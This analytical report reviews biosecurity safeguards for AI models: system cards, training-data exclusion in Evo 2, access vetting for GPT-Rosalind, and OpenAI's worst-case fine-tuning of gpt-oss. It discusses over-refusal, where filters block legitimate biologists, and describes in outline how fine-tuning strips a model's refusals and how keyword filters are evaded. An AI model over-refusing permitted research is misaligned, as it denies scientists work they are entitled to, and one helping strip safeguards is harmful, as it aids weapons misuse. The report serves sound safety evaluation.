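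In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that the model has the same "expanded biological safeguards" as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But Anthropic had loosened Fable 5's filters in August, two months after it published the *System Card* (2026) for that model, so "the same" safeguards could mean the June version or the August one. The model that answers blocked biology questions has also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The Fable 5 card already opens with a changelog of corrections to the text. A similar log of changes to the safeguards would let readers see which version a test result describes.

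The summary also gives the refusal results in words rather than numbers, such as that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests". This is reasonable in a summary if the full chapter gives the rates, the number of requests and the uncertainty. Anthropic also explains a trade-off on cybersecurity, where it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. A similar explanation for biology would help researchers understand why the safeguards block their questions and whether that is likely to change.

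Readers also need to know when a developer would strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so readers can't follow its reasoning from a system card alone. After the November release, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* agreed with the decision to keep the model below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have changed it.

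The length of a report is a poor guide to its quality. Readers learn more about a filter from the four misses out of 309 in the o3 report than they would from pages of description. OpenAI's cards are shorter than Anthropic's, and thezvi's *GPT 5.5* calls the one for that model "stingy" by comparison. If OpenAI published results for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 with the biological filter switched on, readers could compare them with the results without the filter and see how much it reduces the model's ability.

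Safeguards against chemical misuse are harder to assess from these documents. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had some safeguards against chemical misuse but ran no chemical risk evaluations of its own because it prioritized biology. The Opus 5.5 summary covers chemical and biological risks together, then mentions only "biological safeguards", so a reader can't tell whether the filters would also catch a question about making a nerve agent. Fable 5 still barred toxicology in August, which suggests that the filters cover some chemistry. The summary's remark about illegal substances is little help, since a model that is lax about recreational drugs could still refuse questions about weapons.

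A report should give separate rates of missed requests and false alarms for chemistry. False alarms may be especially common there because chemists in industry and medicine have ordinary reasons to ask about toxicity and synthesis.

### Leaving data out of training

Developers can rely on filters and monitoring only if they control the server a model runs on, but many biological AI models run on the user's own computer. A model that takes in and produces sequences also can't refuse requests in conversation, as a chatbot can. Rivera (2025) argues in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that the most robust safeguards for an openly released model are likely to be those the developer applies before release. One of these is data exclusion. A model learns patterns from its training sequences, so it should be poor at predicting or designing kinds of virus that were left out of them.

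The best-documented example is Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute developed with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe its safeguards in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a preprint from February 2025. Nature published the paper in March 2026.

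Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of phages, which infect only bacteria. They then checked the effect in three ways.

Evo 2's developers first measured the model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts the next letter in a sequence, and found that it was high for the genomes of the kinds of virus they had excluded from the training data. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, they compared the model's scores for mutated versions with laboratory measurements of how well those versions worked, and found no correlation. Finally, they tried to make the model produce proteins from viruses that cause human disease, and described the output as "effectively random".

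The result for mutated proteins is the most persuasive because a general weakness with proteins can't explain it. With the same method, Evo 2's scores on bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of leading protein language models.

The main text describes these results in words and leaves the measurements to supplementary figures. Readers also need the results for each broad group of viruses, because an average over many viruses can hide an exception. Brixi and colleagues do not say in their discussion how many attempts the testers made or how skilled they were, so the "effectively random" output is hard to interpret. The tests also show only that the released model is weak on these viruses, not how much of the weakness comes from the exclusion. Comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on the viruses would measure that, although training a second model of this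 size would be very expensive.

Exclusion may not last once outsiders can retrain a model, as Brixi and colleagues themselves caution.

Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the announcement of Evo 2, was less careful than the paper. It said that the scientists had excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would include bacteria and fungi, but the paper describes excluding only viruses. It also said that the team had "ensured" the model would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens, but it gave no figures and did not mention the caveat. A year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post marking publication in Nature, named the excluded viruses correctly and described the tests. It added that future models would need further safety work as they become more capable.

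A second example is ESM3-open, the openly published version of ESM3. Hayes, Rao and colleagues explain in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) that they excluded viral proteins and proteins from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins from its training data. Users can prompt ESM3 with keywords for what a protein should do, so the team also removed keywords linked to viruses and toxins.

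Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving viral proteins out of the training data noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus benchmarks. The Evo 2 results are similar, and Evo 2 learned from DNA rather than proteins, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But poor scores on viral benchmarks don't show whether the model's ability with toxins changed, which matters for chemical as well as biological weapons. They also don't establish that every viral protein the model designs would fail in a laboratory.

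### The cost to legitimate virology

Excluding data from training affects all users equally, whereas a filter can let a vaccine researcher through and stop someone else. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between Evo 2's scores and the fitness of viral proteins, and took this as a sign that the exclusion had worked. But the same result makes the model useless to a virologist who wants to know which mutations will weaken a vaccine. A report should therefore list the result under limitations as well as safeguards, in terms virologists would recognise.

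Evo 2's training data excludes the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic and many other viruses, including those that infect crops and livestock and the harmless ones that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Rivera points out that biological data are already scarce compared with the text available to language models, so tight restrictions on data could hold back useful tools. Rivera also considers filtering the training data much less effective than controlling access to the data, especially when the developer publishes the weights.

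Developers could exclude less data than was left out of Evo 2. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels by how much they expect the data to add to dangerous abilities. The vast majority falls in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. Plain sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which Evo 2 left out, are one level up. The top levels hold data that link a virus's sequence to properties such as how easily it spreads between people. Excluding only the top levels would preserve more of a model's ability in ordinary virology, but might also leave it with more dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and note that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

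They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. That would help researchers train new models, but it would not change a model already trained without the data. A report could state whether the developer has, or plans to make, a version for approved virologists.

Careful choices about what to exclude can preserve useful research. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect people but kept phages, which infect only bacteria. Researchers hope to use phages against bacteria that resist antibiotics, and Arc Institute reports that 16 of 285 phage genomes designed with its models worked in laboratory tests.

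### A model entry for one safeguard

A developer could fit the essential facts about a safeguard into a short table. The entry below does this for Evo 2.

| Item | Published facts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Data exclusion: no genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | The 2025 announcement describes a wider exclusion than the paper does |
| Misuse targeted | Manipulating or designing viruses that cause human disease | No description of the attacker's skills or resources |
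| How tested | Perplexity on excluded viruses; predictions for mutated viral proteins; attempts to generate viral proteins | Main text gives results in words; discussion omits the number of attempts and the testers' skills |
| Ability that remains | Strong prediction for bacterial and human proteins; phage design | No breakdown by virus group in the main text |
| Legitimate work blocked | Prediction for human viral proteins, which showed no correlation with laboratory results | No estimate of the cost to vaccine, crop or gene-therapy research |
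| Who could remove it | Weights, code and training data are public; the paper cautions that the safeguard may not hold | A warning, with no measurement of how long the safeguard would last |

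## How can a report justify limiting who may use a model?

When a developer limits access to a model, some people with good uses for it will not get it. To justify the restriction, a report has to connect a test result to the level of risk it implies, the kind of access that suits this level, and the risk that remains once the restriction is in place.

The hypothetical university laboratory with the vaccine-escape model could justify limiting access by reporting that the model's predictions hold for several more dangerous viruses and that no public tool does as well. It would then rate the risk as high, host the model, and check who applies to use it. A vaccine researcher with bad intentions could still pass the check, and a thief could still copy the weights.

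The argument can fail at any of these points. If a free tool works as well, the restriction inconveniences vaccine designers and barely slows an attacker. A lighter restriction might work just as well, or the remaining risk might be so large that the laboratory shouldn't offer the model to anyone.

### Matching access to risk

The framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI sorts biological AI models into four risk levels. It gives developers a way to use test results to choose what kind of access to allow.

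| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
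| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

NTI's checks tighten as the risk rises. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who must also show a reason for access might have to join a video call or present government identification, and the developer would look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the developer would also check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often go further and ask for a biosafety officer's signature when a customer orders a dangerous sequence. NTI's checks can be lighter because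 a model supplies only information, which somebody still has to turn into a physical organism.

For any level above the lowest, the framework allows a one-step reduction for hosted access, because a host can monitor how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place. A developer who claims this reduction should describe the monitoring, since hosting offers much less protection than the framework assumes if nobody looks at the logs.

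Assigning the level is the hardest part. Carter and Butchello list ways in which eight types of tool could be misused, such as altering a known toxin to make it more harmful. They suggest a higher level for a model that learned from new laboratory data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or performs well across many organisms. But they acknowledge that no settled method exists, and that a full assessment requires knowledge of weapons development that most academic developers lack. Many of the developers and funders they interviewed had made the judgement ad hoc. Two laboratories could easily assign the same model different levels, so a report should name the misuse scenario and the factors behind the chosen level so that others can challenge them.

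The framework is based on interviews and a workshop rather than measurements. It includes no estimate of how much misuse an email check prevents, or how much more a video call would prevent.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is a good test of the four-part argument because its system card describes the tests, the risk rating and the access rules in some detail. OpenAI released it in June 2026 as a version of the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 with further training on life-sciences data. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, and offered it only to organisations it had approved.

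Differences in safeguards explain why OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 but distributed GPT-5.5 much more broadly, even though it treated both models as High. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models, and relies mainly on vetting customers instead.

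The card compares the model with GPT-5.5 and with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer.

| Risk test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
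| Protein-binding prediction | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

OpenAI writes that its new specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, matches or beats GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting, but by the card's figures it scored lower on three of the six tests. Two of those gaps are tiny (the one on ProtocolQA is about one question out of 108). OpenAI may have counted them as ties, but it gives no margins of error that would settle the matter. GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four tests. OpenAI attributes this to Pro's larger computing budget and to not having trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on creating biological threats.

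The best evidence of greater ability comes from TroubleshootingBench, in which scientists took protocols they had used themselves, introduced errors and asked what had gone wrong. Because the protocols aren't available online, the test measures the practical knowledge an amateur lacks better than most tests do. The specialised model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, but some of that lead could be due to chance, because with 156 questions each score is uncertain by roughly eight points either way.

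The last two tests cover design, and each has a threshold for concern. In the protein-binding test, the model must pick the one protein that works in the laboratory from five similar designs meant to attach to the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely binders, so the model needs information beyond those ratings to choose reliably. OpenAI set the threshold at 50% correct, reasoning that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project and that an unreliable model would make little difference.

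A score of 3.13% is oddly low, though it looks reassuring next to that threshold. Picking one of the five proteins at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI reports the result over four attempts, which normally means that one success is enough, and by that standard random picking would succeed about 59% of the time. Either the scoring was stricter than this, or the models often gave no single answer (OpenAI did not tell them that only one protein worked). The card contains no explanation, so readers can't tell how far 3.13% is from a worrying score.

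The DNA test is easier to interpret. The model must redesign a random sequence of 3,000 letters so that a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, binds to it strongly. OpenAI compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and set the threshold at the model winning 80% of the comparisons. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won 13.64%. An attacker who wanted such a sequence would do better with the free program. The scores came from other software, not from laboratory measurements.

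The tests show little extra hazardous ability, so the case for restricting GPT-Rosalind-5.5 rests mostly on the refusals OpenAI removed. That argument can be sound, because a model that answers is more useful to an attacker than an equally knowledgeable one that refuses. But supporting it requires comparing how often each model refuses hazardous and legitimate questions, and the June card has no refusal rates. The gains on useful work were also modest, such as 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 63.2% against 55.8% in predicting the outcome of laboratory protocols. For many approved scientists, the main attraction may well have been that the model would answer their questions.

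### What the card leaves out about vetting

Once vetting replaces refusals and filters, a reader needs to know how well the vetting works. OpenAI says it looks for a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, good governance and the ability to control who logs in. It also verifies that private applicants are real businesses. Customers must limit access to authorised staff and guard against insider threats. OpenAI monitors use, reviews suspicious activity and can revoke access.

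These are sensible measures, but the card contains no results for any of them. OpenAI does not say how many organisations applied, how many it rejected or how many people the approved ones employ. It reports no test of whether a fake company could get approved, or whether someone inside an approved organisation could misuse the model unnoticed. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but the card does not give the group's reasoning. OpenAI had published a miss rate for the filter on o3, but it gives no figures for the main safeguard here.

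The gap matters more as access widens. In April, OpenAI accepted applications only from qualified enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). In May, it added a route for vetted biodefense developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In June, it opened the GPT‑Rosalind series to eligible organisations worldwide (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*), and in September it ended the research preview that the card had described.

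If vetting lets through one dangerous person for every 10,000 users, there would probably be none among 500 users and about five among 50,000. An error rate that was acceptable in April might not be acceptable by the end of the year, even if OpenAI had applied the same checks throughout. A report that relies on vetting should therefore state roughly how many users it assumes, and the developer should revisit the argument when the number of users grows.

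### One model with two sets of safeguards

OpenAI's next release, GPT-Rosalind-6, more clearly separates what a model can do from what it will answer. It came out on 30 October 2026 with the same weights as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI added no training data or fine-tuning. It changed what the model will answer and who may use it, so greater underlying ability can't be the reason for restricting access.

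This time OpenAI published refusal rates for its test of biorisk knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions. Of the two specialised models, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and the older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8%. When refusals did not count as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. The 15-point gap roughly measures what an approved user gains on hazardous topics, and therefore what the vetting has to protect.

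OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The method probably overstates the model's knowledge, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

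The benefits look larger than in June. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0%. The June card had given the older model 63.4% on what appears to be the same set of scientists' tasks, so OpenAI must have changed the questions, the scoring or the conditions. Unless a report explains such a change, readers can't tell how much approved users gain from the new model. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also shows changes to the risk tests. It no longer includes the protein-binding and DNA-design tests, and it adds four new ones, including a screen for whether coronaviruses can enter cells through ACE2, the human protein that the Covid-19 virus uses.

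OpenAI now varies the safeguards among approved customers too. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI's help page for applicants, describes two tiers. Research customers can use GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery customers get the existing 5.5 model, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. This resembles NTI's sliding scale, except that OpenAI adjusts the safeguards as well as the checks on users.

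Anthropic similarly offers Fable to general customers and keeps Mythos for a narrower group under different safeguards. In June, it covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single system card. This is sensible because a test of the underlying model is relevant to both versions, and the safeguards account for the difference between them. A capability threshold alone can't justify the split, since both versions will fall on the same side of it.

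Anthropic needs different evidence to justify its split than OpenAI does. An older model answers the biology questions that Fable's filters block, so Anthropic needs to show how much more Mythos can do on hazardous tasks than that older model. If the gap were small, the filters would be frustrating biologists for little gain in safety. If it were large, safety would depend heavily on vetting Mythos customers, and Anthropic would owe readers the evidence about vetting that is missing from OpenAI's card. Anthropic also loosened Fable 5's filters in August, giving general customers answers it had withheld in June, so any justification written for the June split needed revising.

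### AlphaFold 3 and the commercial objection

Critics of restricted access often suspect that companies cite safety to justify decisions made for business reasons. The best-known case is the release of AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind described the model in Nature in May 2024 without publishing its code or weights. Scientists could use it through a free website, but only for noncommercial work and a limited number of predictions a day. The company said it had consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, about the model's risks. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to Nature, arguing that nobody could properly check or build on the results without the code. Google DeepMind then promised to release the code for academic use, and did so that November, with the weights available to academics on request.

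The number of experts consulted shows that the company took the question seriously, but only a finding could have supported the restriction. The number doesn't show what the experts found or whether any of them thought the code should stay private.

The terms of access to AlphaFold 3 suggest a commercial motive. The model predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with other molecules, which makes it close to NTI's example of a very low-risk model, the kind that anyone should be able to download. Yet only noncommercial users may download the weights. A pharmaceutical company is no more likely than a university laboratory to build a biological weapon, but it might well compete with Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that shares a parent company with Google DeepMind.

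A restriction with a commercial motive can still be useful for safety. Carter and Butchello found that biosecurity was often one of several considerations, alongside licensing agreements and business interests. A company that charges for access also has money to host the model and check applicants, while many academic developers do not. The problem arises when a developer gives one reason for conditions that have different purposes.

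A report can justify limits on who may use a model by giving a separate reason for each condition. OpenAI, for example, bars approved customers from building GPT-Rosalind into products for outside users. The rule may suit OpenAI commercially, but it also has an obvious safety purpose, because unvetted people could otherwise reach the model through another company's product. A ban on commercial use of downloaded weights has no such obvious safety purpose. If a condition is there to protect the developer's business, the report can say so, and readers can then judge the safety argument by only the conditions meant for safety.

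### Vetting people or filtering content

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can reliably recognise a dangerous output from a biological AI model. This is their answer to the objection that a developer could simply block dangerous outputs instead of vetting users. Users can get around keyword filters. Comparing a designed sequence with known pathogens catches close copies but misses new designs, which are what design tools are meant to produce. Current methods cannot yet predict from a sequence whether a protein will be toxic or a virus harmful. A host can more easily find out who is using the model.

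Their proposal is based on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A researcher would apply through a university, company or other research institution, which would confirm the person's identity and purpose and accept responsibility for them. The model's host would decide which institutions to trust, with stricter standards for riskier models, and would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for biological weapons offences. Independent researchers could find an institution willing to sponsor them.

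After admitting a user, the host would still compare the model's outputs with known pathogens. A match would lead to human review, not an automatic block. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher working on influenza vaccines who generates sequences resembling viral proteins. A reviewer would see that this fits the declared project and let the work continue. The same output from someone who had signed up to study mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, would lead to a closer investigation. The host would also monitor each account over time, and hosts would share lists of banned users so that someone expelled from one service couldn't simply move to another.

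Having a reviewer check requests against a user's declared project is a good way to address the false alarms from Fable's filters. A filter that sees only a question about a virus has to treat a vaccine researcher and an attacker alike, while a reviewer who knows the project can tell some of them apart. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's decision to remove refusals for approved customers, provided that somebody actually reviews the suspicious cases.

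Feldman and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they give no figure for how much money laundering the banking rules prevent. They expect the burden on researchers to be small because institutions already approve laboratory work and grants. But a university that had to answer for its staff's use of every model might become slow and cautious. They concede that a government could set up a front institution and that a scientist with a genuine post could misuse a model gradually. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose work could support biological weapons, which suggests that the second problem isn't just theoretical. A report that relies on vetting should list both among the remaining risks. The scheme works only for hosted models.

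### Who gets left out, and who can check

Vetting people by their institution favours those at well-known ones. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. Fair access is one of the two central principles of their framework. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria. One wanted a person to make the decision, because an automated check might reject an unfamiliar university that a person could verify in a few minutes.

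Restricted access can also help poorer institutions, because a hosted model is easier to use than downloaded weights. Whether this outweighs the burden of vetting depends on the price and on who qualifies. OpenAI offers free seats for GPT-Rosalind under its plan for academic laboratories, but only laboratories at US universities can apply. A laboratory elsewhere has to go through an organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement. The June card's account of the risk includes no reason why a virologist in Kenya should have to get access differently from one in the United States. There may be practical reasons, such as the cost of verifying universities in many countries, and a report could give them.

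NTI proposes shared platforms that would host many models and check users on behalf of the developers. Small laboratories would then not have to vet users themselves, which is hard to keep up when staff come and go. However, a shared platform would be expensive to run, and some scientists abroad might not trust one operated by the US government. One interviewee warned that researchers may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear their field could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

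Outsiders also can't see whether a developer applies its criteria fairly. OpenAI's help page tells rejected applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice, but publishes no deadline for a decision and no general grounds for appeal. A developer could reply that applicants' research plans are confidential and that precise criteria would teach an attacker how to pass. Both points are reasonable, and neither prevents it from publishing totals. A report could state:

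- how many organisations applied and how many it approved, by country and type of institution
- how long decisions took, and how many rejections it reversed on appeal
- how many accounts it investigated, suspended or closed
- how many fake or unsuitable applicants got through when testers tried

The last figure would best support a claim that vetting keeps dangerous people out, although a developer might reasonably withhold how the successful fakes got through. An independent body could review individual cases that the public can't see.

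### Applying the same logic to data

The reasoning that links risk to access can start with training data, before a model is finished. One of NTI's interviewees described a biological AI model as a condensed form of its training data, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting the most hazardous data before developers can train on them. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with matching conditions of access.

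At the first restricted level, which covers plain virus sequences, users would go through managed access and the provider would keep a log. At higher levels, users would need accredited identities, then approval for the particular use, and finally screening in advance. For the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they bring their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. British and American health researchers already use similar systems for patient records. A developer who trained a model on the most hazardous data would not be allowed to remove the weights.

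The levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues closely parallel NTI's framework, but the argument for them starts from expectations that the researchers want experiments to check, rather than from a test result. If models turn out to learn enough from plain sequences, restricting the laboratory measurements at the higher levels would achieve less than the researchers hope.

They give more thought than most developers do to who should decide on access. They criticize existing practice using the example of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. They want clear rules, a guaranteed timetable and a way to appeal, all overseen by an independent board that neither funds nor conducts the research. A company that vets its own customers falls well short of this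 because it writes the criteria, judges the applicants and earns money from those it accepts.

Restricting data could also make models safer to share. If the measurements needed to train a model on dangerous viruses were hard to get, developers would have less reason to worry about what strangers might do with its weights. But the proposal covers only new data, so virus sequences that are already public would stay public. The restrictions would matter most for data from future experiments.

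## What must a developer show before publishing a model's weights?

A developer who hosts a model can correct a mistake by tightening a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. Hosted models can change a lot in a few weeks. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models refuse hazardous biology requests, includes runs of the same models from May and July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the hazardous requests in the second run, and GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer. A developer who has published a model's weights can't change the copies other people have downloaded.

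People who download a model's weights can alter the model themselves, so the developer has to assess a version that doesn't exist yet. Its report has to cover the few users who have both the skill and the wish to tamper with the model. Attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated a model's potential harm by reporting how reliably it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures the model as released, which a determined attacker would alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats malicious fine-tuning (further training meant to make a model more harmful) as an essential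 part of any worst-case assessment.

Attackers can also give a model information it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment with a language model that had not learned about biological threats in training. It could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such a model with a search tool does as well on real tasks as one that learned the information in training. It may not, since human experts search the web better than beginners do. A developer who relies on data exclusion in an open-weight language model should still report how the model performs with documents and web search.

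### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how, before releasing them, the company investigated whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also investigated whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

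Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to train gpt-oss-120b, first to stop refusing and then to do better on biology tasks with the help of a web browser. They published only an outline of the procedure and kept the altered models private.

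The first step brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of general ability. The effect was clearest on long-form questions about making biological weapons, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A report with only the released model's score would have looked reassuring.

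Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. They chose o3 partly because OpenAI had already judged it below High.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
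| Know-how that people seldom write down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The altered model also scored below human experts on the two tests that involved finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training, and the company released the original model.

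In outside tests using four sets of questions from SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The claim that gpt-oss falls short of o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests. If o3 really was below High, gpt-oss would be too, even if it matched o3. The conclusion also covers chemical weapons, although OpenAI's four main tests and SecureBio's four were all about biology.

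OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data wasn't halved. Evo 2's developers excluded whole categories of virus and saw a large effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might not gain much by putting biology data back into gpt-oss, but they also list restoring the filtered documents as a way to get more capability out of the model than they did.

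They give other reasons why the true worst case could be higher. They used small training sets and basic tools, and better software for directing the model might have raised its scores. Someone who downloads the weights in 2025 could also apply a technique invented in 2027. The one-to-two-year forecast that STREAM recommends for open weights would therefore have been useful here.

### What METR could and could not check

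Wallace and colleagues hoped that their method would guide other developers, so its flaws matter beyond gpt-oss. Before the release, OpenAI invited outside reviewers to comment on the method. One of them, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

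The review improved the tests. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated models' scores and retested all the models. ProtocolQA deserved the attention because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. If the judgement that o3 was below High depended on that test, an error in it could have changed the verdict on gpt-oss too.

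METR therefore asked what results would have put a model at High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. This is the most serious gap in the published case, because readers know that the altered model stayed below High in OpenAI's judgement but can't tell by how much. If a hosted model fell just short of High, OpenAI could watch its users more closely, but it can't do that for people who run published weights themselves.

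METR also had a narrow brief. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The brief left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, as well as people who might accidentally make the model more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then benefit from the start-up's work without having its expertise or budget. A worst-case estimate based on one attacker's budget does not account for this.

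### What the release adds to what is already free

OpenAI's second question is a test of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already get. Suppose a new model scores 54% on a test of hazardous laboratory skills after malicious fine-tuning, and the best freely available model would score 53% with the same fine-tuning. The release then adds one point. Comparing the new model with the older model's score before fine-tuning, say 50%, would overstate the addition as four points.

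OpenAI did not give the other open models this training, so its comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. A developer could understate what its own model adds by putting more effort into eliciting capabilities from its rivals' models than from its own, so a report should describe the elicitation for every model in the comparison.

The choice of comparison models also affects how much a new release appears to add. Anyone can download open weights, but an attacker using a closed model must get past its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent the most that someone could get by evading those safeguards. A developer who counts everything that o3 can do as already available assumes that evasion always succeeds, and so understates what the new release adds.

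Test scores also leave out practical differences between models. A new model that scores no higher than the old one could still help more people if it runs on cheaper computers, is easier to retrain or makes up fewer answers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison did not cover such factors.

The main weakness of the marginal-risk test is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose specialists agree that a model scoring 60% would be seriously dangerous. If the best published model scores 50%, five developers in turn could each publish a model that scores two points higher than the last. Each could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the fifth model would reach 60%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

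A developer could address the problem by publishing a fixed risk limit before testing and by reporting the total rise in risk since a fixed date, as well as the rise since the last release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release. Such standards would also stop the least careful developer from setting the baseline for everyone else. Even with these measures, the marginal-risk argument has some force, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already freely available.

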